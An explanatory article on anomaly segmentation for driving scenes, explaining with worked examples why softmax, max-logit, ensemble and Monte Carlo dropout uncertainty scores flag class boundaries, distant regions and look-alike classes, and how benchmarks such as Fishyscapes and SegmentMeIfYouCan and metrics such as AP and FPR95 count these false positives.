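# Why pixel-wise uncertainty flags class boundaries and ambiguous regions instead of unknown objects

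## What is anomaly segmentation, and what counts as a false positive?

Anomaly segmentation is the computer vision task of marking the pixels in an image that show an object outside the classes a neural network was trained to recognize. Much of the research concerns driving, where a sheep, a lost tyre or a sofa may be in the lane ahead. Many methods look for such objects by flagging pixels where the network's output is uncertain. But uncertainty is also high along the outlines of ordinary cars and among distant objects, so these methods flag many pixels that don't show an unknown object.

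### A closed list of classes

Anomaly segmentation builds on semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. For street scenes, the usual list comes from the Cityscapes dataset. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes how it was built from video of 50 cities, mostly in Germany. Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images by hand, using 30 classes. The benchmark leaves out the rarest and keeps 19, including road, building, sky, person, car and bicycle.

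For each pixel, a network that has learned this list outputs 19 raw numbers, called logits. The softmax function turns them into 19 probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable class becomes the label. The list has no entry for "none of these", so all the probability goes to the 19 classes and a sheep gets the label of one of them. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tiger in a street scene, which a state-of-the-art network labelled "person" with high confidence.

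*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses "anomaly" to mean an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. A car in a colour the network never saw is not an anomaly, because it is still a car. The definition is less clear for borderline objects. For example, it is hard to say whether a rickshaw is an unusual car or a new kind of object.

An anomaly segmentation method computes an anomaly score for every pixel and flags those that score above a threshold. Flagged pixels on the sheep are true positives, while flagged pixels on the road, a tree or a parked car are false positives because they are in-distribution, meaning they belong to a training class. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sheep but also produces more false positives.

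### Uncertainty as an anomaly score

The network's own uncertainty is the obvious candidate for the anomaly score, and it comes in two kinds. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which more data would not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data would remove.

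Uncertainty at the edge between pavement and road is aleatoric. A single pixel there can cover both surfaces, and annotators draw the line in different places, so the network learns from nearly identical pixels with different labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses this edge as its example and attributes the uncertainty to the mixed labels. Adding more images annotated in the same way would not reduce it.

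A footpath whose surface rarely appears in the training images can cause epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal show a scene in which their network failed to segment a footpath, and epistemic uncertainty rose while aleatoric uncertainty did not. Labelled images of similar footpaths should reduce the epistemic uncertainty.

Under this division, a novel object should produce epistemic uncertainty, because the model has no data on it. Kendall and Gal claim that epistemic uncertainty can identify examples from outside the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. They also report that aleatoric uncertainty was higher at object boundaries and far from the camera, so a score that mixes the two may be high in those places even when there is no novel object.

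The assumption being tested is that high uncertainty marks novel objects. In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) give this assumption as the reason uncertainty appeals to people looking for unknown objects, but they report that the uncertain regions in driving scenes tended to lie elsewhere. Chan and colleagues argue that uncertainty cannot be used to find unknown objects because networks tend to be overconfident on objects they have never seen.

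The assumption can fail in two ways, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. An unknown object may get a low score, like the tiger that was mistaken for a person, so the system misses it. A familiar pixel may also get a high score, which causes a false alarm.

### Errors, ambiguities and unknown objects

A high uncertainty score can mean different things. The network may be about to misclassify a pixel whose correct class is one it can predict, as when it labels a stretch of footpath as road.

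The pixel may instead be ambiguous. At the edge of a parked car, where one pixel covers both metal and hedge, the probabilities split between car and vegetation. Either label is defensible, and the network may well predict the same one the annotator chose, despite its high uncertainty.

The pixel may also show an object from outside the list, in which case no available label is right. Only this case counts as a hit in anomaly segmentation. The cases overlap somewhat, since a pixel on the outline of a sheep is both ambiguous and anomalous, but a car needs to brake for a sheep and doesn't need to respond to a hedge whose label is disputed.

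A tool for finding labelling errors should flag the footpath, and a good measure of uncertainty should be high at the edge of the car. An anomaly benchmark penalises both. Blum and colleagues accept this because nobody can produce ground truth for uncertainty itself, so they test uncertainty estimates on detecting anomalous inputs instead. A bad result on that task shows that an estimate is poor at detecting novelty, but not whether it is a good measure of uncertainty.

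### Void pixels and the test sets

Whether a flagged pixel is a false positive also depends on the annotators, who can label pixels "void" as well as "anomaly" or "not anomaly". Cordts and colleagues told the Cityscapes annotators to use void wherever the content was unclear, and both training and scoring on Cityscapes skip those pixels. Anomaly datasets have kept the practice. In the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, void covers ambiguous cases and things like mountains, water and street lights. These things can appear in the Cityscapes images the network was trained on, but they belong to none of the 19 classes. Chan and colleagues never count a prediction inside a void region as a false positive, so a method can flag an entire mountain without penalty.

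Which objects annotators should label as obstacles is debatable. Lis and colleagues found that some of their method's false positives on a set of road hazards were unexpected objects, such as a garbage bin, that the annotators had not marked as obstacles.

Papers on anomaly segmentation often use the same five test sets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still takes its comparison images from all five.

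Fishyscapes Static is synthetic. Blum and colleagues took validation images from Cityscapes and pasted in objects from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, using only classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas, boats and aeroplanes. They added fog to some backgrounds so that a method could not succeed by comparing the picture with the known original. The hidden test set has 1,000 images, and a public validation set has 30.

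Fishyscapes Lost and Found uses real photographs from the *Lost and Found* (2016) dataset, which has 112 stereo video sequences with 37 types of obstacle on the road. The original annotations cover only the obstacles and, coarsely, the free space in front of the car. Blum and colleagues labelled the rest of the scene so that false positives elsewhere, such as on a house, also count. They dropped the sequences whose "hazard" was a child or a bicycle, because both belong to Cityscapes classes. The benchmark has 100 validation and 275 test images, and the objects are usually very small.

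Lis and colleagues collected the Road Anomaly dataset from the web. Its 60 images, each 1280 by 720 pixels, show animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near the road.

RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, is based on that collection. Chan and colleagues removed poor images and labelling mistakes, then added the void label and 68 new images. The resulting dataset has 100 images, each from a different scene. Its 26 types of anomaly can appear anywhere in the frame and fill between 0.5% and 40% of it.

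The obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, has the more practical aim of testing whether the road ahead is free. It has 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, with 31 kinds of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A known object on the road would also count as an obstacle under the track's rules, but Chan and colleagues chose objects that are also anomalies. Everything outside the road is void, so the outlines of buildings and trees, where a boundary-sensitive score would go wrong, cannot produce false positives here.

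### Measuring the errors

Each threshold divides the scored pixels into four groups: anomalous pixels that the system flags (true positives, TP), anomalous pixels that it misses (false negatives, FN), in-distribution pixels that it flags (false positives, FP), and in-distribution pixels that it does not flag (true negatives, TN). We can calculate three ratios from the sizes of these groups.

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

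FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where recall (the true positive rate) reaches 95%. It is the share of familiar pixels that a system wrongly flags when it detects 95% of the anomalous ones.

Average precision (AP) takes in all thresholds at once. Going from the strictest threshold to the loosest, one weights each precision $P_n$ by the recall gained at that step, as in the formula that scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* implements:

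$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Instead of AP, some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), which AP approximates. AP and FPR95 remain standard. *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for laser-scanner data, uses both and likewise excludes ignored labels.

Suppose an image has 1,000 scored pixels, of which 20 show a cardboard box and 980 show road, cars and trees. For simplicity, suppose also that the anomaly score takes only four values.

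| Flag scores of at least | Box pixels flagged (of 20) | Other pixels flagged (of 980) | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 45 | 75% | 25% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 98 | 95% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

The third row gives an FPR95 of 10%. AP is 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 35%.

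If the box grows to 980 pixels and every recall and false positive rate in the table stays the same, FPR95 is still 10%, but AP rises to about 93% because there are now 931 correct detections alongside the same 98 false alarms. The ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, does not change. The area under it is about 0.95 in both cases, which looks excellent even for the small box, where five of every six flagged pixels are wrong at 95% recall.

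Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make this point for rare positives in general. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP for the same reason, and Chan and colleagues make the precision-recall area their main pixel measure. However, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the precision-recall area is not generally the better measure when classes are unbalanced, and that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are common. The case for AP in driving scenes can still rest on the narrower ground that AP depends on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and a car has to act on its alarms.

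AP values from different test sets are not comparable, because a random ranking of pixels has an AP equal to the anomalous share of the scored pixels. Based on pixel counts from Chan and colleagues, this baseline is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and about 0.3% on both Fishyscapes Lost and Found and RoadObstacle21. FPR95 does not account for how rare anomalous pixels are. An FPR95 of 10% means about 0.6 false positive pixels for every true positive on RoadAnomaly21, and about 37 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

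When unknown objects are small, even modest ambiguity in the rest of the image can greatly reduce a detector's precision. Cordts and colleagues had 30 Cityscapes images annotated twice, and the two annotators disagreed on 2% of the pixels that neither had marked void. In Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which comes from the same camera setup, anomalies fill 0.23% of the pixels. A detector that caught every anomalous pixel and wrongly flagged only the 2% of familiar pixels whose labels people dispute would have a precision of roughly 12%.

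## Why do softmax scores react to boundaries, distance and look-alike classes?

A softmax score measures how far a network's output favours one class over the others, not how closely a pixel resembles the training data. Two classes can be nearly tied at the edge of a pavement, even though it is an ordinary sight, while a sheep may produce a much larger logit for "person" than for any of the other 18 classes.

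### Three scores from the same logits

If $f_k$ is the logit of class $k$ at a pixel, the softmax probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these $p_k$, and the anomaly score is one minus that value. Softmax entropy uses all the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, 0.69 when two classes share it equally, and about 2.94 when 19 classes do.

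Maximum softmax probability and entropy rank pixels identically when only two classes have non-zero probability, but can rank them differently when more classes do. If the top class has probability 0.5, the maximum softmax probability is 0.5 whether one other class has the remaining half or eighteen classes split it equally. Entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.14 in the second.

*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) divides entropy by its maximum to scale it from 0 to 1, then flags pixels above a threshold, which is 0.7 in one example. With 19 classes, a pixel scores 0.7 when its probability is split evenly among about eight of them. A pixel split evenly between two classes scores only 0.24, so this threshold would not flag a clean boundary between road and pavement. It would also miss any unknown object whose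 probability went mostly to two or three classes.

The max logit is the largest logit $f_k$, and its negative serves as the anomaly score. Adding the same number to every logit changes the max logit but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 10 and 4 give the same probabilities as logits of 6 and 0, but the max logit is 10 in the first case and 6 in the second.

### Why a split probability can be correct

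Segmentation networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that equals $-\log p_y$ at a pixel whose annotated class is $y$. Suppose the training set has many nearly identical pixels from the edges of parked cars, and annotators labelled a fraction $q$ of them "car" and the rest "vegetation". If the network gives "car" probability $p$ at all of them, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

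The derivative is zero when $p = q$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the label frequency. With $q = 0.6$, predicting 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.67 nats per pixel, while predicting 0.99 gives 1.85.

Training therefore pushes the network toward high entropy at such a pixel. Real networks only approximate the output that minimizes the loss, but a larger network or a longer training run would still leave the probability split, because the remaining loss comes from the labels.

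The survey *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) concludes that the entropy of a prediction is a reliable sign of novelty only when there are no ambiguous inputs. Street images don't meet that condition because each one contains boundaries between classes.

### What happens at a boundary

Mixed pixels and inconsistent annotation make the boundary between two classes uncertain, and lens blur or motion can widen the uncertain strip. If 30% of the pixels just inside a kerb are labelled as the class on the other side, the ideal prediction there is 70% to 30%, with an entropy of 0.61 nats.

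Low resolution inside the network widens the strip further. Segmentation networks generally classify at a lower resolution than the input and then enlarge the result (Some and Namboodiri, 2024, *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks*). The network used in *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021), for example, has an output stride of 8, so its encoder, the part that extracts features, reduces a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels to a grid of 256 by 128 cells. Each cell covers 64 pixels and may contain both road and pavement.

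The network must then fill in values between the cells. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) tested two common architectures, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+, which both do this by bilinear interpolation just before softmax. Along a row or column, the interpolated logits change linearly between neighbouring grid points.

Suppose two grid points lie eight pixels apart, one on the road and one on the pavement. The logits for road and pavement are (10, 0) at the first point and (0, 10) at the second, and the other 17 classes are negligible. The table shows the logits from the first point to the midpoint, after which the values mirror those before it. The last row shows an unknown object that the network labels "road" with a margin of 6.

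| Position | Logits (road, pavement) | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy (nats) | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10, 0 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 10 |
| 1/8 of the way | 8.75, 1.25 | 99.94% | 0.005 | 8.75 |
| 2/8 | 7.5, 2.5 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| 3/8 | 6.25, 3.75 | 92.4% | 0.27 | 6.25 |
| Midpoint | 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 | 5 |
| Unknown object | 8, 2 | 99.75% | 0.017 | 8 |

The object has lower entropy than the five positions from 2/8 to 6/8, so any entropy threshold that flags the object also flags those positions. This happens even though the network has learned both surfaces well and its predictions are confident at both grid points.

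Max logit gives the same ranking here, since it falls below 8 at the same five positions. But max logit doesn't depend only on the margin. If the object's logits were 6 and 0, its entropy would still be 0.017, but only the midpoint would have a lower max logit. Max logit therefore does better than entropy when an unknown object produces weak logits for every class.

Real networks behave similarly at boundaries. Some and Namboodiri compared DRN, a convolutional network, with two transformers, OneFormer and SegFormer, on the Cityscapes validation images. All three made errors in similar places, many of them along object edges, and the highest entropy mostly coincided with the errors. OneFormer's entropy was fairly high almost everywhere, but it still peaked in these places.

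Strong contrast in the image does not explain the pattern. Some and Namboodiri also ran a filter that finds visual edges, and the networks correctly classified the pixels at most of the edges it found, especially edges inside a single object. Errors occurred along edges where the annotated class changed. Their comparison of edges and entropy uses only example images, so it shows where entropy peaks but not how much of the total entropy lies at boundaries.

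Other researchers measure uncertainty separately in a segment's interior and at its boundary. *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation* (2018) averages uncertainty over each region, counting a pixel as interior only if all eight of its neighbours belong to the same segment. *Uncertainty estimates for semantic segmentation* (2024), on processing motor insurance claims, does the same because boundaries are typically more uncertain.

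Training a network to estimate confidence directly doesn't remove the effect. Angus and colleagues added a confidence output to PSPNet, and it seemed mostly to learn where the class boundaries were. They attribute this to the training loss, which lowers confidence where prediction errors are likely.

Newer models also draw inexact edges. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports that road masks from a prompted segmentation model tend to stop a few pixels short of kerbs, pavement edges and guardrails.

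### Why distant regions score high

An object's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. An object 100 pixels wide at 16 metres is 16 pixels wide at 100 metres. The width of the uncertain strip along its boundary changes much less, because it depends largely on the spacing of the network's grid and on how precisely annotators draw.

For a square object $s$ pixels wide with an uncertain band $b$ pixels deep inside its outline, the share of the object that lies in the band is

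$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2b}{s}\right)^2$$

A 4-pixel band just inside the edge of a square covers 15% of the square if it is 100 pixels wide, 75% if it is 16 pixels wide, and all of it if it is 8 pixels wide. Poles, traffic signs and people's legs are narrow, so the band covers them completely at much shorter distances than it does a car.

The far end of a street contains many small objects close together, so most of its pixels are near a class boundary. A score that reacts only to boundaries would therefore also appear to react to distance.

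Loss of detail raises uncertainty even inside an object, away from its outline. A car 16 pixels wide spans only two cells of a grid with eight-pixel cells, and each cell also draws on the car's surroundings. Blur can remove the features that distinguish a truck from a bus, or a pedestrian from a cyclist (labelled "rider" in Cityscapes). Several labels then fit the object's few pixels, and softmax divides the probability among them.

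Angus and colleagues show a Cityscapes image in which entropy is high on the side of the street shaded by a building and for most pixels at the end of the road. This single image doesn't establish how entropy varies with distance. They suggest that shadows, occlusion and distant objects help explain why the methods they tested do much worse on pixels than on whole images. A shadow that changes the output for thousands of pixels might have little effect on a single label for the whole image.

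### Look-alike classes

Some Cityscapes classes are hard to tell apart anywhere in the image. A low barrier may be a wall or a fence. Cityscapes also separates terrain, such as grass, from vegetation, such as trees and hedges, and an overgrown bank can pass for either. If annotators labelled similar banks both ways, the lowest-loss prediction again splits probability between the two classes, but the split can cover the whole bank instead of a strip a few pixels wide.

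*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2022) identifies this as a general problem with the maximum softmax probability. When classes look alike, a classifier may have low confidence in a familiar image just because the exact class is hard to determine. The paper proposes using the maximum logit instead. If a barrier has logits of 8 for both wall and fence, and much lower logits for every other class, wall and fence each get a probability of about 0.5 and the entropy is about 0.69, but the maximum logit is still 8.

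Their main evidence comes from classifying whole images. In an earlier version of the paper, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores on CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes. The area under the ROC curve was almost the same, at 90.1% with the maximum softmax probability and 90.2% with max logit. On Places365, which has 365 often similar kinds of scene, using max logit raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. This fits the explanation that overlap between classes causes the problem, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

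The 19 street classes are closer in number to CIFAR-10's 10, but several overlap heavily. Large ordinary regions also cause errors in later methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes uncertainty-based methods as prone to false positives on trees and sky.

### How much max logit helps

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested both scores on driving scenes. They built StreetHazards in a driving simulator and placed 3D models of animals, furniture and other foreign objects in its streets. For BDD-Anomaly, they used real images, treated motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies, and removed every image containing one from the training data. Max logit reduced FPR95 from 33.7% to 26.5% on StreetHazards and from 24.5% to 14.0% on BDD-Anomaly. It also raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 6.6% to 10.6% on StreetHazards and from 3.7%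 to 5.4% on BDD-Anomaly.

In the example images from Hendrycks and colleagues, both scores were high at class boundaries, though max logit was less so. They suggest that a "hand-off" between classes may explain the difference. If the logit for pavement reaches 10 before the logit for road begins to fall from 10, the pixel in between has logits of (10, 10). Its entropy is 0.69, but its max logit is still 10.

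Such a hand-off cannot happen if the logits move in a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), because one falls exactly as fast as the other rises. In practice, the hand-off seems incomplete. *Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (2023) describes boundary pixels as having lower logits than pixels at the centre of a segment, and Jung and colleagues likewise treat low scores at boundaries as a source of false positives for max logit.

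Jung and colleagues compared all three scores on the same DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes. Each cell gives AP first and then FPR95.

| Test set | Maximum softmax probability | Softmax entropy | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 6.0% / 45.6% | 13.9% / 44.9% | 18.8% / 38.1% |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 14.2% / 34.1% | 21.8% / 33.7% | 28.0% / 28.5% |
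| Road Anomaly | 20.6% / 68.4% | 22.4% / 68.2% | 24.4% / 64.9% |

Max logit is the best of the three on every set, but it still flags more than a quarter of the familiar pixels at 95% recall. Entropy has a higher AP than the maximum softmax probability, perhaps because it distinguishes a tie between two classes from probability spread over more classes. The two have nearly the same FPR95.

The advantage of max logit also depends on the network. Jung and colleagues tested a smaller ResNet-50 backbone on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Max logit had a higher AP than the maximum softmax probability (9.0% against 3.5%) but a worse FPR95 (49.0% against 45.0%).

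Shoeb and colleagues ran a similar comparison on DINOv2, a newer image encoder that learned its features without labels. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, a filtered version of the Lost and Found data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 60.2% for max logit and 36.9% for entropy. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, both scored 42.7%. Both tests cover only the road area, which has few boundaries between known classes, so fewer false alarms at boundaries are unlikely to explain much of max logit's gain on LostAndFound-NoKnown. More likely, the unknown objects had low logits overall, and softmax discards that overall level.

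### Rare classes and the scale of max logits

A tail class is a training class with few examples. Hendrycks and colleagues count 10,229 bicycles but only 180 trains in BDD100K, the source of BDD-Anomaly. A network that learns to match label frequencies gives a tail class a low probability when a shape is ambiguous. If a distant shape fits both "bus" and "train", and 95 of every 100 such shapes in the training data were buses, the ideal probability for "train" is 5%. When the shape is a train, the network either mislabels it or, as more detail appears, passes through a stage where the two labels have similar probabilities.

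Part of this uncertainty is epistemic, because more training images of trains would reduce it. Trains are so rare in the training data that they are only slightly more familiar to the network than anomalies. Trains and motorcycles are known classes in Cityscapes but anomalies in BDD-Anomaly, so whether a high score on a train counts as a false positive depends on the benchmark's list of known classes.

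Max logit has an additional problem with rare classes. Jung and colleagues plotted max logits by predicted class and found that each class has its own range. Unknown objects that the network labelled "road" had higher max logits than real trains labelled "train". A single threshold that flagged those objects would therefore also flag the trains.

The training loss allows this because cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits at a pixel, so confident "train" and "road" predictions need not have logits on the same scale. For example, logits of 14 for road and 6 for the next-highest class give the same two-class probability as 8 for train and 0 for the next-highest class. An unknown object on the road with logits of 11 and 5 then has a higher max logit than the train, even though its margin is smaller. Jung and colleagues therefore standardize max logits within each predicted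 class before applying the threshold.

Energy, a related score, has a similar weakness. It combines all the logits as $-\log \sum_k e^{f_k}$ and behaves like a smoothed version of the negative max logit. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) shows familiar background pixels with a high anomaly score by energy but a low one by entropy. That would happen if, say, a background patch had a small logit for its correct class and even smaller ones for the rest. Using logits therefore removes some false positives but adds others.

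Known classes can also get higher uncertainty scores because they look different from the training examples. Angus and colleagues ran networks trained on Cityscapes on images from Indian roads, where the same classes appear with different buildings and road infrastructure, and average entropy was higher. Flagging a building as unknown because its front is in an unfamiliar style would be a false alarm. Because of this shift in appearance, they scored only cars as familiar and auto-rickshaws as unknown in the Indian images.

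### Why an unknown object can get a confident label

The loss is an average over training pixels, none of which shows a sheep. The labels determine the best probability at the edge of a parked car but not for the sheep, where the output depends on how the network happens to extend what it learned about other classes.

Softmax can turn weak evidence into a confident label. Logits of 2 for "person" and −4 for every other class are low compared with those of a typical pedestrian, but "person" still exceeds each other class by 6, the same margin as with logits of 8 and 2. The exponential also magnifies modest margins. With two classes, a margin of 3 gives the leading class a score of 95%, and a margin of 6 gives it 99.75%. Jung and colleagues cite the exponential's rapid growth as one reason networks may be highly confident about unknown objects.

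An unfamiliar texture can also produce strong logits. In most segmentation networks, the last layer multiplies a pixel's feature vector by one weight vector per class. Ignoring any constant term, doubling the feature vector's length without changing its direction doubles every logit, and therefore the gap between the top two. An object that strongly activates a few features may get a very confident label even if that combination of features never occurred in training.

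In one example from Angus and colleagues, both of their networks labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, with entropy similar to that of the real cars nearby. In another image, the network labelled a flooded road as "road", again with low entropy.

But the network sometimes mislabels an unknown object and still gives it a high anomaly score. In a photograph from the Lost and Found data, Angus and colleagues' network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road, yet the maximum softmax probability clearly marked them as anomalous. The crates looked enough like road for it to be the top-scoring class, but not by a wide margin. Such cases explain why softmax scores do better than chance and why researchers keep using them as a baseline.

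The outline of an unknown object often has higher uncertainty than its interior. Suppose a network confidently labels a sheep "person" and the surrounding road "road". The logits for the two classes must cross somewhere between the two regions, so entropy rises there, as it would around a real pedestrian, and forms a ring around a confident interior. If the network labels the whole object "road", the logits need not cross, and the ring may be faint or absent. If it divides the object among several classes, as happened with one of the auto-rickshaws that Angus and colleagues show, the crossings also produce high entropy inside the object.

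A high-entropy ring around the sheep can make the detector look better than it is, because the heatmap shows the viewer where the sheep is. But the ring has the same cause and about the same entropy as the outline of any pedestrian. Part of it also falls on the road outside the sheep, where it counts as a false positive. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists the boundary pixels of anomalous objects among the places where softmax scores often perform poorly.

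A confident interior raises FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. If the ring extends 4 pixels inside the outline, it covers 15% of a square object 100 pixels wide and 75% of one 16 pixels wide. Neither is enough for 95% recall, so the threshold must drop to the entropy of the interior. For the object in the table, that is 0.017 nats, and at that threshold a detector also flags five of the nine positions between road and pavement, along the whole kerb.

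## Do Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles avoid the problem?

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles solve only part of the problem. Both produce several predictions for each pixel, so a score can depend on how much those predictions differ instead of how evenly each one splits between classes. That removes false alarms at edges where every prediction has the same split between two classes. But the sampled models may place an ordinary edge in slightly different positions, which still raises the score there, and they may all give an unknown object the same confident label, which keeps its score low.

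### Several predictions for one pixel

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same images from different random starting weights, so their final weights also differ. At test time, every network processes the image, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax probabilities. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) gives five to ten networks as the usual size, because each one needs its own training run.

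Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends, but this method keeps it on:

1. Train the network with dropout in some of its layers.
2. Run the test image through the network many times, switching off a new random selection of units on each pass.
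3. Average the softmax outputs to get the prediction.
4. Measure how much the outputs differ at each pixel.

The justification is Bayesian. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and a posterior distribution gives the probability of each setting. Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for a large network. *Bayesian SegNet* (Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla, 2015) relies on Gal and Ghahramani's result that training with dropout fits an approximation to the posterior. Each random pass is then a sample from this approximation. Researchers often treat the members of an ensemble as samples too.

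Sampling slows prediction. Kendall and colleagues' network took 35 milliseconds per frame without sampling and 90 milliseconds with ten samples. Kendall and Gal's network has to run in full for every sample, and they report that 50 samples often made such networks 50 times slower.

### Splitting the entropy

Suppose $M$ sampled models each give a pixel a set of class probabilities, with $p_k^{(m)}$ the probability of class $k$ from model $m$ and $\bar p_k$ the average over the models. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It splits exactly into two parts:

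$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from each model's prediction to the mean:

$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_k^{(m)} \log \frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}$$

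Writing the logarithm as a difference turns this expression back into predictive entropy minus average entropy. Mutual information is zero when all the models give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are spread evenly across the classes, and it grows as the models' predictions diverge. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

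Average entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which gives some hope that mutual information could distinguish unknown objects from class boundaries. At the edge of a parked car, well-trained models should all learn the same split in probability between car and vegetation, so the ambiguity should raise the average entropy. No training label determines the output on a sheep, so the models should disagree about its label, which should raise the mutual information.

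This interpretation is still common. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the decomposition standard for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) says that mutual information isolates epistemic uncertainty.

### Three pixels, four models

The table shows three pixels for which four sampled models choose between road and pavement. Entropies are in nats.

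| Pixel | Probability of road, by model | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: kerb, same split in every model | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B: kerb, edge in two positions | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| C: unknown object | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

Pixel A has the highest predictive entropy possible with two classes, but its mutual information is zero, so, as hoped, a threshold on mutual information would not flag it.

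Pixel B can arise when two models place the kerb one pixel further left than the other two do. Each model draws a sharp boundary, so the models label only the pixel between the two positions differently. If the shift is the same along the whole kerb, a thin line of high mutual information appears between two familiar surfaces.

Real boundaries are softer than this, so the effect is smaller but still present. In the earlier interpolation example, the gap between the road and pavement logits changed by 2.5 per pixel. If two such models place the crossing point one pixel apart, mutual information halfway between the two positions is 0.16, and it rises to 0.42 if they place it two pixels apart.

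Both scores fail at pixel C because the models agree on "road", which gives the object a much lower score than pixel B. Mutual information would work well if the models gave the object different labels. For example, if each of four models chose a different label with probability 0.97 and divided the rest equally among the other three labels, mutual information would be 1.22, above the maximum of 0.69 at an edge between two classes.

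Softmax can also hide disagreement about an object that the models label confidently. Suppose two models differ by 2 in the gap between their road and pavement logits. At an edge where the gaps are 1 and −1, mutual information is 0.11. On an unknown object where the gaps are 7 and 5, it is only 0.0012.

### Epistemic uncertainty is broader than novelty

The high score at pixel B may be correct. If annotators draw kerbs by a consistent rule, more labelled kerbs would bring the models' edges together, and disagreement that more data would remove is epistemic by definition. If the annotators are inconsistent, more data should push every model toward the same split between classes, as at pixel A.

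Epistemic uncertainty therefore covers anything about the labels that more training data would settle. That includes the exact position of an edge, how a rare class looks from behind, and how to label a kind of object the network has never seen. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would produce some false positives when used to detect unknown objects.

The decomposition's original purpose fits this broader meaning. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues proposed it in 2011 for active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. If the models disagree about where a kerb is, it is sensible to label that kerb, even though it is not an anomaly.

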